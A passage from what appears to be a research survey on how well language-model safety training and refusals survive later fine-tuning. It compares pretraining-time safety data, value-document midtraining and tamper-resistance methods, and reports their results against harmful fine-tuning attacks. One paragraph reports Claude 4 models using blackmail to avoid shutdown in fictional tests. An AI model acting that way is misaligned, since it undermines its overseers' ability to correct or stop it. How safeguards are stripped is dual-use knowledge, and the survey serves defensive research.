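The results for bad behavior don't fit the idea that the effects of earlier training last longest. The model that read about misaligned AI throughout pretraining ended up less misaligned than the model that read no synthetic documents at all. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier to target in post-training. They trained only one model per condition, so chance differences between runs could also have contributed.

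Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of timing from the effect of quantity in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*. They pretrained models with 135 million weights on about 10 billion tokens of web text, post-trained them on text about music, and then fine-tuned them on chemistry. In the first experiment, they varied how much of the music data they mixed into pretraining, from none to all of it, and post-trained every model until it stopped improving. The models then did about equally well on music, but after the chemistry training, those that had seen more music data during pretraining had forgotten less.

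These models had also seen more music text in total, so in a second experiment Feng and colleagues showed every model the music data exactly once and varied only how much of it came during pretraining. Moving more of it into pretraining made the models worse at music before the chemistry training but better at it afterwards. They conclude that the best split lies between the two extremes, because early exposure makes the ability durable and later training makes it strong. They saw similar benefits from early exposure in models with a billion weights, and when instruction following replaced music or chemistry. They measured loss on text, so it is uncertain whether refusal would respond the same way.

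In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) come closer to studying refusal. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens, at first using only safe text. After 0%, 20% or 60% of the tokens, they began adding safety data, which included harmful web pages rewritten to explain the dangers and harmful requests paired with refusals. A fourth model never received these data. All the models then received the same instruction tuning, including some refusal training, and one pass over the GSM8K math problems.

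Starting early, though not necessarily immediately, gave the best protection after the mathematics training. A start at 20% fits both the paper's summary, which favors 20% to 60%, and its description of the fine-tuned models, which favors 0% or 20%. The model that started at 20% saw a fifth less safety data than the one that started at 0%, which suggests that the amount of data isn't all that matters. Starting at 0% was clearly best when the model generated text by avoiding continuations that it associates with a warning tag from pretraining.

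### Values added after pretraining

Pretraining a model again is expensive, so some developers train a finished model on similar documents instead. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, tested how long the effect of such training lasts. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 2,500 synthetic documents that associated AI assistants with compassion for animals, and another on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. They then trained both copies on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals. The table shows both copies' scores on a test of reasoning about animal welfare.

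| Ordinary instructions afterwards | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents had a much larger effect than the answers at first, but most of that advantage disappeared after 2,500 ordinary examples, and the difference was not statistically significant after 5,000. The documents contained about 27 times as many relevant tokens as the answers, so even much more training data did not guarantee survival. Both scores rose between 2,500 and 5,000 examples, probably because they also depend on general skill at answering questions.

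Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the order of training may explain why their results conflict with those of Tice and colleagues. Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained models on their documents after instruction tuning, while Tice and colleagues did so before it. Quantity may also explain the conflict, because even the smallest set of documents Tice and colleagues used was about 100 times as large. Models trained on the animal documents also showed more compassion toward people than models trained on documents about urban density, and this effect lasted longer, remaining after instruction tuning.

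Anthropic has used similar documents on its Claude models. In tests with fictional dilemmas, Claude 4 models sometimes used blackmail to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this mainly to gaps in safety training, which consisted mostly of ordinary chats and included almost no tasks in which the model acts on its own. They argue that in unfamiliar situations the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining about how AI systems behave, partly from science fiction. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which supports this explanation.

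Unlike the reversion that Ji and colleagues describe, this kind requires no further training, because the safe behavior never extended to those situations. A benign fine-tuning run could appear to destroy safe behavior when it had only made the model treat more requests as unfamiliar, though Kutasov and colleagues don't test this.

Researchers trained a base model on stories about admirable AI characters and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, to change the behavior the model falls back on. After some generic chat training, the model's blackmail rate was 19%, compared with 65% without the documents.

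Kutasov and colleagues then checked whether such gains survive reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. They compared three versions of a smaller model trained on the documents with one that wasn't. The three versions kept their advantage throughout and continued to improve. But they were trained on tasks that reward harmless behavior, which the researchers chose as the most likely to reduce misalignment. The result shows that the documents and later safety training complement each other, but not whether the gains would survive a customer's fine-tuning on unrelated data.

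### Why longer pretraining can make a model easier to damage

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found that pretraining a model for longer can make its abilities less likely to survive fine-tuning. They took checkpoints of OLMo-1B from different points in its pretraining and fine-tuned each on Anthropic's collection of human preference data, choosing the learning rate that worked best on the new task.

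The pretrained model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. But after fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint did about 3% worse at following instructions than the 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint, and about 2% worse on a test of school science. Overall, it performed about as well as a checkpoint with half as much pretraining. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. They did not see it in models with 7 billion weights, which they also tested up to 3 trillion tokens.

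The OLMo checkpoints came from a single run in which the learning rate fell over time, so later checkpoints differed from earlier ones in learning rate as well as in amount of data. To separate the two, Springer and colleagues pretrained models with 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero by the end of each run. When they added random noise of a fixed size to the weights, predictions on ordinary web text worsened more in models that had been pretrained for longer. The same was true when they fine-tuned the models at a fixed learning rate. The researchers call this pattern progressive sensitivity.

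Their explanation uses a two-layer linear network that learns features one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. Learning a feature of strength σ reduces the error by σ², but it also requires larger weights in both layers. Each layer then amplifies the noise in the other. With d inputs and noise of typical size γ in each weight, learning the feature changes the error after noise by

2dγ²σ − σ²

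With 100 inputs and noise of size 0.1, learning a feature of strength σ changes the noisy network's error by 2σ − σ². A feature of strength 4 therefore lowers the error by 8, even with the noise, while a feature of strength 1 raises it by 1. Longer pretraining adds more of these weak features, until the extra error from noise outweighs what the model gains.

Fine-tuning in this network likewise changes only the features that the network has already learned. If it runs to completion without a penalty, it moves each one to the strength that the new task requires. Suppose a feature has strength 1 in the old task and 3 in the new one. After fine-tuning, a network that had learned the feature has an error of (3 − 1)² = 4 on that part of the old task, while a network that had never learned it has an error of only (0 − 1)² = 1.

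A penalty on distance from the starting weights reduces this damage but also limits learning of the new task. Lower learning rates had the same two effects in the experiments with small language models. Longer pretraining kept helping when the best learning rate for fine-tuning fell quickly as pretraining went on. When that rate fell slowly or stayed the same, general ability after fine-tuning eventually declined. A developer who reuses the fine-tuning settings from an earlier checkpoint could therefore do more damage to a later one.

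### How early learning could help while sensitivity rises

These findings are compatible if a model's overall sensitivity to change is separate from the durability of a particular behavior. Progressive sensitivity describes the total damage a given change does to what a model learned in pretraining. Feng and colleagues compare how well one ability survives in models with the same amount of pretraining. A model could become more sensitive overall while its earliest and strongest features remained relatively safe.

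The linear network shows how this could happen, although Springer and colleagues don't draw this conclusion. In the example with noise, a feature of strength 4 reduces the error by 16 but adds back 8 through its sensitivity. A feature of strength 1 adds back twice as much error as it removes. These amounts don't change when the network learns more features, so longer pretraining increases the total damage without making the strong features more fragile. If refusal resembles a weak feature learned last, it would be among the first behaviors to suffer. But a feature's strength in this network depends on the task, not on when training began, so the network is only an analogy for the effects of early exposure.

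Progressive sensitivity might also explain part of what Ji and colleagues observed in TinyLlama. If a model with more pretraining responds more strongly to the same training step, training on unsafe examples would reduce its safety faster at first, even if nothing pulls it back toward its pretrained behavior. The changing learning rate that complicates the OLMo comparison probably affects the TinyLlama checkpoints too.

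An experiment could separate these explanations by independently varying the total amount of pretraining and the point at which a fixed amount of safety data is introduced. Every resulting model would then need the same harmless fine-tuning, at several learning rates. Existing studies each vary only one of these factors, or change the amount of safety data along with its timing.

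## Training a model to withstand later fine-tuning

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can ignore projectors and special adapters, so some researchers try to build the protection into the checkpoint itself. The newest methods protect well against light fine-tuning but poorly against heavy fine-tuning.

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, gave Llama-2-7B a form of safety training called BECON. They then fine-tuned it with LoRA on 800 school mathematics problems and 200 harmful examples. The model gave harmful responses to 3.7% of malicious prompts, compared with 23.9% after ordinary safety training, and scored higher in mathematics (15.4% against 10.9%). When they fine-tuned on harmful data alone, the harmful response rate was 1% in one of the milder runs but above 50% in the heaviest. They conclude that BECON slows harmful learning but doesn't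 prevent it.

### Making harmful tasks slow to learn

BECON is a form of model immunization, which aims to make a checkpoint hard to fine-tune on harmful tasks but not on useful ones. Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, defined this aim using the condition number κ, here the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature of the loss. For a bowl-shaped loss and a suitable learning rate, gradient descent satisfies

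‖w_t − w*‖² ≤ (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ ‖w₀ − w*‖²

where w* is the best solution and t counts the steps. The bound halves in about 2.4 steps if κ is 4, and in about 11 if κ is 16.

Suppose someone trains a new output layer on frozen linear features θ. Up to a constant, the curvature matrix is H = θᵀKθ, where K measures how strongly the task's inputs vary in each direction. The harmful and useful tasks share θ, but each has its own K. For example, let K be diagonal, with entries (4, 1) for the harmful task and (1, 4) for the useful one, so κ is 4 for both. If θ doubles the first direction, the entries of H become (16, 1) for the harmful task and (4, 4) for the useful one. κ is now 16 for the harmful task and 1 for the useful one.

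To find such features, Zheng, Bai and colleagues minimize

R_ill(H_harmful) + R_well(H_useful) + L_useful

The last term is the ordinary loss on the useful task. In terms of the singular values σ of H, the other two are

R_ill = 2 ÷ (mean of σ² − smallest σ²)

R_well = ½ (largest σ² − mean of σ²)

so the first shrinks as the harmful curvatures spread apart, and the second shrinks as the useful ones become equal.

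The experiments used image classifiers, with recognizing car models as the stand-in for a harmful task and ImageNet as the useful one. On ResNet-18, κ rose 2.4-fold for cars and fell by 30% for ImageNet, but ImageNet accuracy dropped from 68.2% to 62.4%. On a Vision Transformer, κ rose 7.9-fold for cars, and ImageNet accuracy rose slightly, from 81.8% to 82.8%. The experiments covered only training a new output layer on frozen features, which excludes most fine-tuning of language models.

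Nguyen and colleagues point out that a high condition number doesn't guarantee slow learning, because the bound above is only an upper limit. Suppose the harmful loss is ½(16x² + y²), so κ is 16, and the weights start at (1, 0). With a learning rate of 1/16, gradient descent reaches the minimum in one step, because all of the error lies along the steep direction. BECON therefore also tries to put the checkpoint on a plateau, where the harmful loss has a small gradient. Its objective is

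L_align + λ₁[L_harm(θ) − L_harm(θ′)] + λ₂ min‖g_k‖² − λ₃ max‖g_k‖²

L_align is the ordinary loss on refusals, and θ′ is the model after a simulated harmful step of length ρ. The bracketed term is how much that step lowers the harmful loss, which is about ρ times the length of the harmful gradient. In practice, BECON gives more weight to the examples that the step changes most. Each g_k is the gradient on one small group of harmful examples, and its squared length is a proxy for curvature that takes little compute.

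Most of the protection came from the plateau term. In the mathematics test, the plateau term alone lowered the harmful rate from 23.9% to 10.4%, while the curvature terms alone lowered it to 20.1%.

A plateau might also protect refusal from fine-tuning on harmless data. By the first-order rule, one step on new data changes the harmful loss by at most η‖∇L_harm‖‖∇L_new‖, which is small if the harmful gradient is small. A high condition number does not limit the change in this way. But the bound applies only near the starting weights, and the experiments barely test it because fine-tuning on clean mathematics data did almost no damage even after ordinary safety training. The harmful rate was 2.1% with ordinary safety training and 1.9% with BECON.

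Immunization moderately reduced ordinary ability. Accuracy fell from 76.3% to 71.7% on school science and from 59.0% to 55.3% on a test of common sense, but hardly changed on MMLU. Fine-tuning on harmless data still worked. The immunized model reached 88.5% on news topics, compared with 84.1% without immunization, and 16.0% on school mathematics, compared with 18.2%.

### Training under simulated disturbances

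An older approach leaves the speed of learning alone and tries to make refusal tolerate the changes that fine-tuning causes. Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), in *Vaccine*, observed that a model's internal activations on safety prompts drift during harmful fine-tuning. They therefore add an artificial drift during safety training and solve

min over w, max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ, of the average of L(f_w,ε(xᵢ), yᵢ)

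Here xᵢ is a harmful prompt, yᵢ is a safe answer, and f_w,ε is the model with a shift ε_l added to the activations of each layer l. Every training step has two passes. The first finds the direction in which a shift would raise the safety loss fastest, and sets ε to a shift of total length ρ in that direction. The second adds the shift and updates the weights so that the model still gives the safe answer. The extra pass doubles the training time. *Targeted Vaccine* (2024) shifts only selected layers, which reduces the memory needed.

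Huang and colleagues applied Vaccine to Llama-2-7B, then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples, of which 10% were harmful and the rest were film reviews. The resulting model gave harmful answers to 48.2% of prompts, compared with 55.2% after ordinary safety training, and was almost as accurate on the reviews (93.8% against 94.4%). Most of the Vaccine model's safe behavior survived this fine-tuning, but the model had already given harmful answers to 43.8% of the prompts beforehand.

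Li, Si and colleagues included Vaccine as a baseline in their SaLoRA tests, where three of the four chat models were much safer at the start. These are the shares of harmful answers after LoRA fine-tuning on the harmless Alpaca data at rank 16:

| Model | Plain LoRA | LoRA with Vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-chat-7B | 23.7% | 20.2% |
| Llama-2-chat-13B | 15.7% | 32.5% |
| Llama-3.1-Instruct-8B | 11.7% | 41.1% |
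| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 82.5% | 76.8% |

Vaccine helped two models slightly and seriously harmed the other two. Li, Si and colleagues suggest that their alignment set of about 300 examples was too small. This is plausible, since a narrow set could displace some of the models' existing, broader safety training. The 256 extra safety examples that Guo and colleagues used had a similar effect on a Llama model.

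A successor called Booster simulates a change to the weights instead of the activations. Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, write its update as

g_safe + λ(g_harm − g′_harm)

where g_safe is the gradient on refusals, and the other two are the harmful gradients before and after a small simulated harmful step. This discourages weights from which such a step would make fast progress, much as BECON's plateau term does. Akram and colleagues combined Booster with Vaccine and found that the combination produced the least harmful content after fine-tuning, while Booster alone kept more explicit refusals. They used only ten prompts and one run per setting, so this difference could easily be chance.

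### Training through simulated fine-tuning

One small step is a poor imitation of a whole fine-tuning run. Meta-learning, which chooses starting weights by how a model performs after further training, allows a more realistic simulation. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, used it in a method called TAR, which minimizes

λ_TR × average of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ_retain × L_retain(θ)

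attack(θ) returns the weights after a simulated harmful fine-tuning run of 64 steps. L_TR measures how unsafe the resulting model is, and L_retain penalizes the released model for losing ordinary ability or changing its activations on harmless text. TAR treats the simulated run as a fixed displacement δ to avoid calculating how every step depends on θ. It computes the gradient of L_TR at θ + δ and applies that gradient to θ.

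Suppose a model refuses whenever a score is positive, and the simulated fine-tuning run lowers that score by 3. Ordinary safety training might stop at a score of 2, which the run would lower to −1, so the model would stop refusing. Training that accounts for the run continues until the score is, say, 5, which leaves a score of 2 after the run. Fine-tuning that lowers the score by 6 would still make it negative.

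TAR did little to preserve refusals and made the model much worse at conversation. Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct in five ways and then gave it harmful requests designed to get past refusals. The average attack success rate was 63.9% with TAR and 72.5% without it. Before any of this fine-tuning, TAR had lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

TAR kept restricted biosecurity knowledge out of a model much better than the next best method. Averaged over up to 26 kinds of later fine-tuning, accuracy on biosecurity questions was 35.2% with TAR and 61.3% with the other method; guessing would score 25%. But accuracy on the knowledge TAR was meant to preserve fell by an average of 10.6 points across three restricted subjects. Protection varied with how closely the later fine-tuning resembled the runs simulated during TAR training.

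*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) makes longer simulations affordable. Its method, PATCHER, simulates 300 steps of harmful fine-tuning, records the displacement δ, and reuses it for 1,000 steps of safety training with the loss

αL_safe(θ + δ) + (1 − α)L_safe(θ)

It then repeats the cycle with a new simulated run. Training takes 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training, or 1.55 times if the two stages run in parallel.

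The paper tests PATCHER on Qwen2.5-1.5B by fully fine-tuning the model on 800 mathematics problems and 200 harmful examples. The table shows attack success rates after this fine-tuning, first with harmful examples from the collection used in the simulations and then with examples from a different collection.

| Safety training | Same collection | Another collection |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56.0% | 76.1% |
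| Vaccine | 72.6% | 84.5% |
| Booster | 57.4% | 77.7% |
| TAR | 91.2% | 97.0% |
| PATCHER | 18.2% | 71.4% |

PATCHER preserved the model's ability to learn mathematics, and most of its refusals survived in the first test. In the second, its advantage over ordinary safety training shrank from 38 points to 5, though it kept a lead of 10 to 14 points on two other sets of harmful requests. The older methods did worse than ordinary safety training here, although PATCHER's developers may not have found the best settings for them.

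### Durability under broader evaluation

Most claims of durability have weakened under broader testing by other researchers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that independent evaluations have found far less resistance than developers claim. In *A Few Steps Further* (2026), Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues reviewed fifteen defenses and retested six on four open models. In all 72 runs, the protected model ended up more harmful than at release, although one defense kept harmfulness low on one model.

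Their explanation is that every defense prepares the model for a limited range of later changes, and that nothing enforces the protection after release. *Antibody* (2026) likewise notes that this kind of safety training needs to be done only once but stays static afterwards. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) also proves that slowing down fine-tuning can't guarantee safety against an adversary with enough skill and resources.

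These results concern people who want to remove a model's safeguards. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own customer questions is not trying to do that, and it stops once the model has learned the task. A defense that only delays the loss of refusal might be enough for such a company. However, apart from the uneven results for Vaccine, there is little evidence from fine-tuning on harmless data that weakens refusal.

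### Telling wanted changes from unwanted ones

A checkpoint that no training could change would keep all its refusals but couldn't be adapted to new tasks. Huang and colleagues came close to this extreme when they combined Vaccine with a penalty on changing weights that matter for safety during the user's fine-tuning. With a very strong penalty, the harmful rate was 43.0%, about what it had been before fine-tuning, but accuracy on film reviews reached only 54.4% instead of 93.8%. The tradeoff was milder with Vaccine alone, where raising ρ from 0.01 to 10 lowered the harmful rate from 54.4% to 44.2% and accuracy on the new task from 94.4% to 89.0%.

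A better method would resist only unwanted changes, so it would have to identify them before the later data is known. Immunization does this using one sample of harmful data and one of useful data, and works only if the two differ in the right way. Zheng, Bai and colleagues show that if the main directions of both tasks line up perfectly, in the same order of strength, no features can make one task as slow as possible and the other as fast as possible. In the small example, if K had entries (4, 1) for both tasks, any θ would give both tasks the same condition number.

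Real tasks overlap too, so a checkpoint that resists learning from harmful examples will probably also be slow to learn from harmless ones with similar gradients. TAR's 10.6-point drop may understate this problem, because the test left out subjects closely related to the restricted ones.

Zloczower and colleagues also describe defenses that make a model lose general ability when it is fine-tuned on harmful data, so that anyone who removes the safeguards gets a less useful model. A customer could accidentally cause the same damage with harmless data that moves the weights in a similar direction.

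Blocking a subject during pretraining also hinders people who have legitimate reasons to fine-tune on it. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed medical text from the pretraining data and also trained the model at intervals to predict such text badly. A model with a billion weights then needed more than 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as it would have needed after filtering alone. Stronger suppression also weakened some of what the model was supposed to keep, though this trade-off improved with size. The resistance applies to anyone who trains the model on medical text, including a clinic that wants to adapt it for its doctors.
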